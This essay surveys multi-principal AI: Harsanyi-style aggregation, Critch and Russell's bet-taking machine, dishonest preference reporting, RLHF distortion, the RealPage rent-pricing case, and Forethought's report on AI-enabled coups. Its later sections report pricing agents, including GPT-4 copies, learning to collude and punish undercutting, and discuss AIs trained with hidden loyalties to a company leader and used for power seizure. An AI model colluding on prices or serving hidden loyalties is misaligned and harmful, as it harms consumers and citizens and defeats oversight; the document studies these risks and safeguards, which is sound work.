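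The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's aims must be a weighted sum of its members' aims. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Ben likes strawberries, and neither likes coconuts. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Each person has a half chance of getting the fruit they like in either lottery, so a ranking that respects both people's interests must treat the lotteries as equally good. If we score two coconuts as zero, then pleasing both people is worth exactly as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Ben alone.

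The sum needs weights because utility, the number that measures how much someone wants an outcome, has no natural unit. A machine built on Harsanyi's result would set each principal's weight at the start and never change it.

The proof assumes that Ann and Ben agree about the coin. If Ann is confident of heads and Ben is confident of tails, both would be very happy with a lottery that pleases Ann on heads and Ben on tails. They would no longer be indifferent between the two lotteries, so the proof would no longer establish the sum.

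### The cake and the theorem

Critch and Russell illustrate the problem with a robot that will divide a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

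No fixed weights can produce it. A robot that gives Alice's interests less than a third of the total weight will always give the cake to Bob. If it gives them more than two-thirds, it will always give the cake to Alice, and if the weight is in between, it will always split the cake. Critch and Russell also show that no way of breaking ties at exactly a third or two-thirds gets round this.

Their theorem describes what every Pareto-optimal policy looks like. For some pair of starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the machine always chooses the action that maximises

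*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂.

Here *E*₁ is how well Alice would expect to do if the machine took that action, after updating her own beliefs on what the machine has seen. *P*₁ is the probability Alice's original beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its own past actions. *E*₂ and *P*₂ are the same quantities for Bob. The machine therefore judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each person's weight by how well they predicted its observations. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are always equal and drop out of the comparison, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

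Intuitively, two people who disagree about the future can always find a bet that both expect to win. If the policy doesn't already include every such bet, both would welcome adding a missing one, so the policy isn't Pareto-optimal.

The proof needs only basic geometry and probability. Because the machine can choose at random between policies at the start, the pairs of expected utilities it can offer Alice and Bob form a shape with no dents. Any point on the outer edge of such a shape maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. A single imaginary decision-maker would maximise the same sum if they were unsure whether they were in a world where Alice is right about the facts and her aims are the ones to serve, or in a world where the same is true of Bob. This person would update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, and would come to favour Alice's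 aims whenever the evidence favoured her beliefs. Critch points out that the two worlds are a fiction. A Pareto-optimal machine behaves as if good predictions showed someone's aims to be right, even if nobody believes that they do.

### From equal weights to 16 to 1

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the machine observes something that Alice had given a probability of 0.8 and Bob 0.2. Their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. After a second such observation the ratio is 16 to 1, and Alice has about 94 percent of the total weight.

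The machine still does whatever both of them want, and when they disagree, Bob gets his way if he has more than sixteen times as much at stake as Alice, so he doesn't simply get a seventeenth of everything. Anyone with over two-thirds of the weight gets the whole cake, and Alice passes that mark after one observation. If Bob had been certain that the observation couldn't happen, his weight would have fallen to zero and stayed there.

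The weight also doesn't necessarily go to whoever understands the world better. Suppose the machine makes ten yes-or-no observations. Alice gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 each time and Bob gives it 0.2, but each answer is actually a fair coin toss, so the two are equally wrong. There is about a 75 percent chance that one of them ends up with at least sixteen times the other's weight.

A machine built for two people can thus end up serving mostly one of them, even if nobody seizes power and nothing malfunctions. A single principal doesn't face this risk, because there is nobody else for the weight to move to. Counting the principals is enough to show that the risk exists, but not that the shift has happened, because the machine still has two principals afterwards.

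### Should the machine take the bet?

Critch doesn't recommend building machines this way. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he said the theorem was not normative and called it "simultaneously a negative result", because the dynamics it describes can lead to many bad outcomes.

Some economists had already questioned whether people's agreement matters much when they agree only because their beliefs conflict. Mongin (2016) calls this "spurious unanimity", and Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society needn't endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces impossibility results about combining the preferences of people with imprecise beliefs to spurious unanimity.

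*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) offers a test for telling a mere bet from a useful deal. Everyone must want the deal, and there must be some single belief under which everyone would want it. Suppose a founder who is 90 percent sure that her company will succeed sells half the profits to an investor who puts the chance at 30 percent. This deal passes because the investor would also want it at 90 percent. The cake policy fails because Alice prefers it to splitting only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below a third. If we can add up their utilities, the policy is also wasteful, since the winner gets 30 and the loser nothing, whereas splitting gives them 40 in total whatever the colour.

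The machine could instead form a compromise belief. Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that, under mild conditions, only one family of rules lets a group have coherent preferences and update them by Bayes' rule. Under these rules, the group adds up its members' utilities with fixed weights and takes a geometric average of their probabilities. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's average is 50 percent red, and the robot splits the cake. But such a group sometimes rejects what all its members want. In Dietrich's example, two men both want to fight a duel because each is 85 percent sure of winning, but the group preference is against it.

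Refusing bets could work against Critch's purpose. Suppose Alice and Bob could each build a robot alone and would expect 25 from it. They would agree to share a robot that takes the bet, which they each value at 27, but not one that always splits the cake, which they each value at 20. Critch told Filan that he cares about Pareto optimality for this reason, because a needlessly unattractive plan is more likely to fall through. Two rival states may therefore never agree to build a machine that protects whichever of them turns out to be wrong. I think that protection still matters a good deal when a mistaken forecast could leave a whole country without a say, but insisting on it could lead to an arms race.

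### What Alice and Bob know about each other

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob still disagree even though each knows the other's beliefs before they build the machine, each knows that the other knows, and so on, so they have already learned whatever they can from the disagreement. In practice, Bob may have seen evidence that Alice hasn't. She would then want to hear it before they settle on a policy, and Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange.

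Critch told Filan that he doubted people often reach a disagreement that both sides fully understand. Two people arguing about privacy from AI systems might trace their disagreement to a prediction about whether losing it will leave people distressed, without noticing that they mean different things by "distressed". A machine that shifted weight between them according to this prediction would penalise one of them for using the word differently.

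Alice and Bob must also report their beliefs honestly, and the cake example shows why they might not. Suppose the starting weights are equal and the robot believes what they report. If Alice claims to be only 50 percent sure of red, she still gets the whole cake when it is red. When it is green, she keeps enough weight to get half, because her reported belief gave green a higher probability than her real one does. By her real beliefs she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob can do the same. The table gives what each would expect by their real beliefs.

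| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27 each | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice reports 50-50 | Alice 29, Bob 18 | 20 each |

Alice is better off making the false report whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. If both do it, they get 20 each and lose the advantage expected from the theorem. Critch lists this kind of problem among open questions. He also mentions that Alice could exaggerate how well she would do without a deal to get Bob to offer her a larger starting weight.

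### Misleading a machine about what you want

People can also lie about their preferences. An assistance game is a model in which a robot works for a person whose aims it has to infer, often by watching what the person does. A single person has every reason to help the robot learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that works for several people and tries to maximise their total payoff. In that case, each person may gain if the robot learns something slightly false about their aims.

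Suppose a heating system sets the temperature to the average of what two people choose during a trial week. Alice wants 18 degrees and Bob chooses 24. Alice should choose 12, because the average is then 18.

A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that design alone can't remove this problem. A procedure that doesn't involve chance can give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if it allows at most two outcomes or lets one person dictate. Adding chance permits little more than lotteries over these two kinds of procedure. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues apply the result to robots that learn from demonstrations, in cases where people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstration.

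They also tested the manipulation in a small simulated grid, where a robot learned from one path shown by each of two people. When the two people's tastes overlapped, the second person did best by showing the path she actually preferred. When the first person cared about something else entirely, the researchers' program found a misleading path that served her better. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up later that year, showed that a person can quickly compute the misleading demonstration that benefits them most for a widely used family of learning methods, so the difficulty of computing one does not protect those methods from manipulation.

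Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversation, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Tay's creators wanted it to talk like an ordinary person, and many of its users wanted to be entertained, so its principals had conflicting aims. The pranksters succeeded partly by sending it extreme messages, much as Alice chooses 12 degrees.

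One remedy is to make people live with the results of their demonstrations. Alice is less likely to choose 12 degrees if the trial lasts all winter. The follow-up paper proves that honesty is everyone's best strategy, under any procedure, if the demonstration matters enough to them compared with what the robot does afterwards. Even when it matters less, it can reduce the opportunities to gain by lying. In a vote among three people on three options, such opportunities exist for a third of possible preferences if voters don't personally receive what they vote for. This falls to a ninth if each voter also receives the option they vote for and cares about that as much as about the result of the vote.

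This remedy is weakest for the most important AIs, because when two states build a powerful AI together, almost everything they care about happens after they have told it what they want.

Serving several people is harder for a robot than serving one, even if they are all honest. A robot that watches one person choose well soon learns that person's favourite option and can pick it. When it watches several people, it learns everyone's favourite but not how much each of them cares. Two housemates might slightly prefer an option that a third can't stand, and a robot that sees only their top choices will pick that option every time. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues prove that a robot that learns first and then commits to an option can keep losing welfare for as long as it runs.

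### Training one model on many people's preferences

Companies that train language models face a version of this problem with far more people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a single scoring function to all the comparisons and trains the model to score well. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as a model trained for a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. They asked how badly such a model could serve the real users on average.

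They measure distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could have achieved to the average utility the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what was possible. They assume that the more people prefer one answer to another, the more likely they are to choose it, and a parameter *β* sets how sharply choices follow preferences. At *β* = 5, someone who finds one answer perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one more than 99 percent of the time.

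If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about *β*/2. At *β* = 5 this is roughly 2.5, so users could end up with about 40 percent of the achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback matches this limit when *β* is large. It trains a model to maximize how often users would prefer its answers to those of its strongest possible rival.

RLHF does worse, with a worst-case distortion of at least about *β* even in the simplest setting. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. It can even be unlimited, depending on how the developer picks the pairs of answers to compare. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that skips the separate scoring step, has the same distortion as RLHF in the paper's model.

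These bounds are worst cases and don't measure how well any existing chatbot serves its users. They do isolate the effect of having many people, because enough comparisons from one person with stable tastes would reveal those tastes and the distortion would disappear. The bounds also assume that people choose sincerely, so strategic users could make the distortion worse. A company's published rules about whose instructions its model should put first can settle some open conflicts, but they can't recover how much people care, because the comparisons never contained that information.

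### After one side has lost the bet

If the robot sees that the cake is red, Bob gets nothing from an agreement he had valued at 27, and he would gain by breaking it. Critch and Russell say that contracts of this kind could make negotiations more successful "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" once the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case in which the principals keep some control over the machine after building it.

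If Bob is a controller as well as a principal, and so can switch the machine off, he can threaten to do so unless Alice gives him back some of his weight. Alice can foresee this, so the deal was never worth 27 to her. If Bob can't switch it off, the agreement holds, but he may be stuck with a machine that mostly serves Alice, even on matters unrelated to his mistake. For example, two states that share a defence AI might disagree about whether a third state will rearm. If the third state does, the state that thought rearmament unlikely loses influence over everything the AI decides, including how to patrol that state's own border.

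A state that has lost most of its weight in the machine's decisions could fight its partner for control, whereas a lone principal who regrets an instruction has no partner to fight. The state might stay in the agreement because it still expects later observations to favor it, but that expectation gives it little reason to stay if the machine's next decision is irreversible. It would have a reason to fight even though the machine was doing exactly what both sides had agreed, which is the kind of conflict Critch hoped shared control would at least prevent.

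## One pricing program for many landlords: RealPage

Companies that license the same software usually don't choose its policy together, as Alice and Bob did, but one program may still end up making similar decisions for all of them. The US government says this happened when competing landlords bought rent-setting software from RealPage, a Texas company. The landlords were many principals with one system, or multi/single in the 2020 grid. Economists have also studied the multi/multi case, in which each seller has its own pricing algorithm. Prices can rise in both cases. Higher bills are far from a catastrophe, but researchers have real data on them.

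### How the software set a rent

RealPage sold three pricing programs. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), shared much of their code. RealPage bought the third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in 2017 and ran it separately. The most detailed public description of all three comes from the government's amended complaint, printed in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint gives only the government's side, and RealPage settled with the department before trial.

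Landlords who used YieldStar or AIRM gave RealPage private details of every lease, updated each night. These included the rent after discounts, the length of the lease, and how many people had visited or applied. RealPage gathered similar data through its other products, so it could see confidential information on over 16 million apartments, although only about 3 million used the two pricing programs. AIRM turned the data into rents as follows:

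1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained AIRM's models of supply and demand on millions of leases from many landlords. It used the results for every AIRM client in the country.
2. Each night, AIRM forecast vacancies and applications for each type of apartment in a building, and recommended a new rent if leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast.
3. AIRM also compared the building with similar ones nearby. If their rents went up, it recommended an increase even when the building's own supply and demand were in balance.
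4. To choose the size of the change, AIRM used competitors' leases to estimate how many renters the landlord would gain or lose at each price.
5. Once the landlord had settled on a rent for that type of apartment, AIRM calculated a price for each unit and each length of lease. It charged more for leases that would expire when many others did, because a glut of empty apartments would push rents down.

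AIRM treated the lowest rent among comparable buildings as a "hard floor" and the highest as a "soft ceiling". If those rents ran from $1,400 to $1,800, it might recommend $1,850 but never $1,350.

LRO worked differently. Its users typed in information about competitors each week, which they had found on public websites or obtained by asking.

### What the government alleged

In August 2024, the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. They added six large landlords as defendants the following January.

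Section 1 of the act forbids agreements that restrain competition. Each landlord had its own contract with RealPage, an arrangement antitrust lawyers call hub-and-spoke. The government alleged that through these contracts landlords had agreed to share sensitive data and to align their pricing by using the software as designed. Neither claim required the landlords to have agreed on a particular rent. The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, where its share was about 80 percent.

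Some of the evidence came from people at the companies. A RealPage vice president said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing and holding the industry down. One landlord described another RealPage product's use of subscribers' private data to suggest rents as "classic price fixing".

Landlords also talked to each other directly. In September 2020, Camden's head of revenue management asked a counterpart at Greystar, a competitor, how much it was raising rents on renewal. Greystar's director answered and also described its plans for the next quarter. If conversations like this one caused rents to rise, the increases depended little on how many pricing programs landlords used.

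### Who controlled the program?

The landlords had some of the powers of a controller. Every morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's or enter a different one. But RealPage made accepting much easier than refusing. A manager could approve all the recommendations at once but had to justify each refusal in writing. A RealPage pricing adviser usually reviewed the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. An auto-accept setting approved changes within set limits, by default 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, though landlords could change the limits or turn the setting off.

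It is unclear how often landlords followed the advice. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites a report that managers accepted 80 to 90 percent of recommendations. The Justice Department says that the final rent was within 1 percent of the recommendation only 40 to 50 percent of the time, and within 5 percent more than 85 percent of the time. The last figure is weak evidence that landlords followed the advice. On a rent of $1,500, 5 percent is $75, which is more than either of the main estimates of what coordination through the software added to rents, so a landlord could stay within that margin and still cancel the whole effect.

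Landlords could overrule the program on a particular rent, but only RealPage could change how it worked for everybody. RealPage chose the training data, the floor and ceiling rules and the default settings. If one landlord had quit, the others would have kept sharing the program. A landlord who stayed and overrode every recommendation could still end up with prices that reflected competitors' data, because after the landlord's decision, AIRM adjusted prices to account for expiring leases.

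Many landlords controlled the rents of their own buildings, but RealPage alone controlled the rule that connected those rents. RealPage's staff also connected the landlords. In at least 683 zip codes, different landlords' buildings had the same pricing adviser.

### How much did rents rise?

Calder-Wang and Kim studied rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019 their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They used press releases, archived websites and social media to work out which management companies had adopted which program, and when.

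A pricing program can raise rents without any coordination by reacting to a boom sooner than a person would. Such a program should also cut rents sooner in a slump, and Calder-Wang and Kim found that it did. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less and filled more apartments than similar buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more vacancies.

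Coordination is harder to detect. When a landlord raises the rent, some tenants leave for other landlords, and a program that serves the landlords as a group would count those tenants as only partly lost. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) takes its figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. It reports that a typical building loses about 4.8 percent of its demand if it alone raises its rent by 1 percent, but only about 1.9 percent if every building does the same. Higher rents are therefore much more profitable for a group than for a landlord acting alone.

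Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments, then tested whether the data better fitted the assumption that each landlord maximised its own profit or that all users of a program maximised their combined profit. Before RealPage bought LRO, the combined-profit assumption fitted better among YieldStar users and among LRO users, but there was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. Rents under the two assumptions differed by about $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim put the annual total at about $1.5 billion, although $25 a month on the 4.2 million apartments they mention comes to about $1.26 billion.

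The result for LRO fits poorly with the government's case, which centres on the pool of private data, because LRO's users mostly supplied their own information about competitors. A common design may have been enough to produce coordination, or the landlords may have coordinated in some other way. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and don't claim to know how the coordination arose or whether it was illegal.

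White House economists estimated in White House (2024) that nearly a quarter of multifamily rentals used a RealPage algorithm. They put the cost of coordination higher than Calder-Wang and Kim did, at an average of $70 a month per apartment in buildings with the software, and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Both calculations rely on Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of how renters respond to price, so the White House figure is not independent support for theirs.

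Sceptics doubt that landlords using the software could have had much power. RealClearMarkets' *Why Algorithmic Pricing Rather Benefits Consumers* (2024) points out that no more than 35 percent of rented multifamily properties used such software in even the most affected markets, so renters could go elsewhere. This limits the possible overcharge but doesn't rule one out, because landlords who coordinate gain whenever a tenant leaves one of their buildings for another of them, even if most tenants who leave go to an outsider.

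In an article published by PYMNTS, the economist Luke Froeb, the mathematician Steven Tschantz and the law professor Daniel Sokol object that when nearly all apartments are full, competitors have little room for tenants who leave, so there is already little competition for coordination to reduce. They think this explains why the $25 estimate is so small. They also note that a landlord may sensibly keep an apartment empty in the hope of stronger demand later, so vacancies alone are poor evidence of collusion.

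Sharing information could also change rents without collusion, because landlords who forecast demand better will set different prices. In a preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from coordination. RealPage denies wrongdoing, and one of its lawyers complained of "a great deal of misinformation" about the software, according to the Rental Housing Journal's *RealPage Agrees to Proposed Justice Department Settlement Over Rent Price-Fixing*.

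### The settlements and the new laws

RealPage and the federal government agreed to settle in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. RealPage paid no damages and admitted nothing, according to Fortune (2025). The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out what it must do for up to seven years:

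- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. It may use the landlord's own data and anything public.
- RealPage may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases.
- Each landlord must choose its own auto-accept limits, and RealPage may not reward or require acceptance.
- If a recommendation can go 5 percent above the ceiling, it must also be able to go 5 percent below the floor. The landlord picks the percentage.
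- A monitor checks RealPage's compliance for at least three years, and the government may inspect the source code.

A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who rented apartments priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Greystar and LivCor, two of the landlords in the Justice Department's case, each agreed to pay $7 million to nine states. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states argues the department's deal didn't end their own claims against RealPage. The District of Columbia's case was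 due to go to trial in March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date.

Several states have restricted rent-setting algorithms. New York's ban on rental software that performs a "coordinating function" between landlords took effect in December 2025, and RealPage sued over it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It forbids competitors to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" only when they do so in restraint of trade. It also forbids anyone to coerce a user into adopting the recommended price. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The firm adds that the law doesn't define "coerces", so courts will have to decide whether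 something like RealPage's review of refusals counts. Connecticut, New Jersey and Washington have also passed restrictions.

Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, object that such laws are vague and differ from state to state, so companies can't easily tell what is legal. The objection has some force, because this uncertainty may lead companies to drop useful software, and a program that reacts faster to a recession can lower rents.

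### When every seller has its own algorithm

Much of the research on separate algorithms builds on a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm set its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47, while a cartel would charge about 1.92. Each firm has its own algorithm, which picks one of 15 prices every round. The algorithms are given no information about demand, no way to send messages, and no instruction to cooperate.

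The algorithms learn by trial and error, using Q-learning. Each one keeps a score for every price it could charge after every possible pair of prices in the previous round, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each round, it adjusts one score based on the profit it just made and the best score available for the next round. At first it often picks prices at random, but it gradually settles on whichever has the highest score.

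After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the two algorithms typically made about 85 percent of the extra profit a cartel would have made over ordinary competition. The figure was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

The high prices could have meant only that the algorithms had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. The algorithms had learned to punish undercutting and then go back to high prices, which is how human cartels deter their members from cheating.

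Q-learning algorithms may need very long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Language models avoid the long training because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds and told each to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level, although no one suggested that the agents collude.

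Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) ran a similar game with GPT-4o three times for 300 rounds, and labels its two prompts "Collusive" and "Competitive". A firm could therefore choose a prompt that leads to high prices without realising it, or choose it on purpose and deny it.

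These experiments use two nearly identical agents in a very simple market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms use different models, prompts and data, and examines which of these differences would break up collusion. The GPT-4 results are good evidence that separate agents can collude, but they don't show how common collusion is.

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In a 2020 working paper, they estimated that adoption raised profit margins by about 9 percent on average, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28 percent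 if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, possibly because the algorithms needed time to learn.

A station with no local competitor has nobody to collude with, so the lack of an effect there suggests that the software changed competition and didn't just choose better prices. But the stations may not have had separate programs. The researchers inferred adoption from pricing patterns, which don't show who supplied the software, so two neighbouring stations could have bought it from the same company. The best-known field study of separate algorithms may therefore include some cases that resemble RealPage.

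### Comparing the two arrangements

A program shared by two landlords can raise their rents because it has information about both. Separate algorithms have to react to each other's visible prices, and high prices last only if undercutting leads to retaliation or something else keeps each algorithm from trying it.

The difference affects what an investigator can find. RealPage had contracts with its customers, records of the data they supplied, marketing material and source code, and its executives had described the product's benefits in writing. Two firms with separate algorithms might have nothing comparable. An investigator could collect their prices and perhaps run copies of the algorithms to test whether they punish undercutting, as Calvano and colleagues did, but might not find an agreement between the firms.

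US law treats a shared pricing hub differently from separate algorithms that each learn to charge high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and competitors who independently charge similar high prices generally don't break it. When competitors all have contracts with one supplier, the government can argue that those contracts amount to an agreement. Calvano's algorithms could raise prices at least as much as a hub does, and their owners might have done nothing illegal.

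A shared program is also easier to fix, since one settlement with RealPage changed the rules for millions of apartments. But the settlement limits each recommendation mainly to the landlord's own data and public information, which moves the landlords closer to having separate algorithms. These could still respond to competitors' advertised rents. The experiments with separate agents give some reason to check whether rents fall rather than assume they will.

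This evidence comes from apartments, petrol and simulations, so it doesn't show which arrangement is worse. The comparison between YieldStar and LRO is more useful because it concerns one industry. Both programs had many landlords as users, and Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordination among landlords who shared a program but not between users of different programs. This suggests that the number of programs can matter apart from the number of people they serve. However, each program also had its own user meetings, so the people who shared software were also the people who met.

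## A small group commanding many AIs: the AI-enabled coup

With RealPage, many landlords relied on one program. In the reverse arrangement, which the 2020 grid calls single/multi, one person or a small group directs many AIs. A reader who takes "multipolar" to mean "many AIs" would call this world multipolar, even if it were a dictatorship. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how it could come about in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

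In this scenario, AIs surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and cyber offence, and can run robots able to replace soldiers. A small group could use such AIs to seize power even if the AIs had no goals of their own and only followed orders.

### Why seizing power has taken many people

In a military coup, officers use force or the threat of it to replace the government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their own power, often over years, as happened in Venezuela. Both need many people to cooperate. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse.

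One of Forethought's examples of refusal is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973. President Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations helped turn the public against Nixon.

There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies. Some involved tiny forces, such as the sixty troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Even these coups depended on many people, because the plotters needed the rest of the army not to intervene.

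Davidson explained why armies do so in AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, drawing on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they gather the generals, declare that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know they are a majority.

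After a coup, the new rulers still have to run the country. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. With enough capable AIs, such a government could replace the people who had stopped cooperating with it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their systems internally, also argues that a small group with advanced AI might not need the many conspirators that a traditional coup requires. Neither work can cite a case where this has happened. The history is good evidence that human cooperation has mattered, but the claim that AI could replace it is a forecast.

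### Loyalty and access

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is that AIs in the army or civil service could be openly loyal to a single leader. A president might insist, during a crisis with a foreign power, that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The builders might then train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. Davidson thinks this might be enough for an executive coup even if the president had no better strategic advice than anyone else. The coup might also be legal up to the last step, since the framers of the US Constitution didn't plan for a robot army.

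AIs could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else, most likely a leader of the company that built them. If AIs did most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, and few humans would be in a position to notice. In 2025, Forethought judged that the deceptive behavior that researchers had trained into AIs was still basic and easy to discover. Davidson told AXRP that a company that built in hidden loyalties would run a serious risk of getting caught, perhaps years later when somebody tested an old model with new methods. He also expects a real army to use hundreds of different AI systems, which would be much harder to subvert than a million identical robots.

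The remaining factor, exclusive access to the most capable systems, is where the number of AIs matters most directly. An AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker works about 1,800, so a million AIs as capable as people would do the work of nearly five million people. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of them. If a few executives or officials kept the best ones to themselves, they would have far more help with strategy, persuasion and weapons research than anyone trying to stop them.

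Filan suggested that a coup would be harder if the AIs were as diverse as people are. Davidson replied that a coup could succeed with only 10 percent of the AIs secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Diversity among AIs therefore offers limited protection unless some of them, or the people in charge of them, are prepared to step in. But people who worry about AI takeover also want to avoid AIs that intervene in a political crisis on their own judgement.

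### What might prevent it

Forethought's proposed safeguards try to restore the obstacles that a plotter used to face:

- **Divided command.** Separate officers could each control a small group of weapons, or large groups could require approval from several officials, with a possible veto for judges.
- **Separate suppliers.** An army could buy AIs from several developers, so that one company's hidden loyalties wouldn't be in all of them. This fails if every supplier used the same company's AI to design its products.
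- **Human responsibility at home.** Autonomous weapons could be barred from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave any human uprising to human soldiers, who can refuse.
- **Inspection.** Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties, with access to the model's internal workings and training data.
- **Shared access.** Legislators, courts and auditors could have AIs as good as the president's.

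In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar was also enthusiastic about giving several branches of government the best AI. She warned that power could become concentrated through gradual changes as well as deliberate coups, which is a problem for safeguards designed to detect a plot.

Governments have long divided their armed forces to make coups harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians could lose control of AI-dependent states, cites research on this practice but adds that dividing control of AI helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Suppose a general, a judge and a minister each hold an off-switch for a robot army. If all three switches send their signals through one data centre, its director can disable them all, so dividing control among three officials gives a false sense of security.

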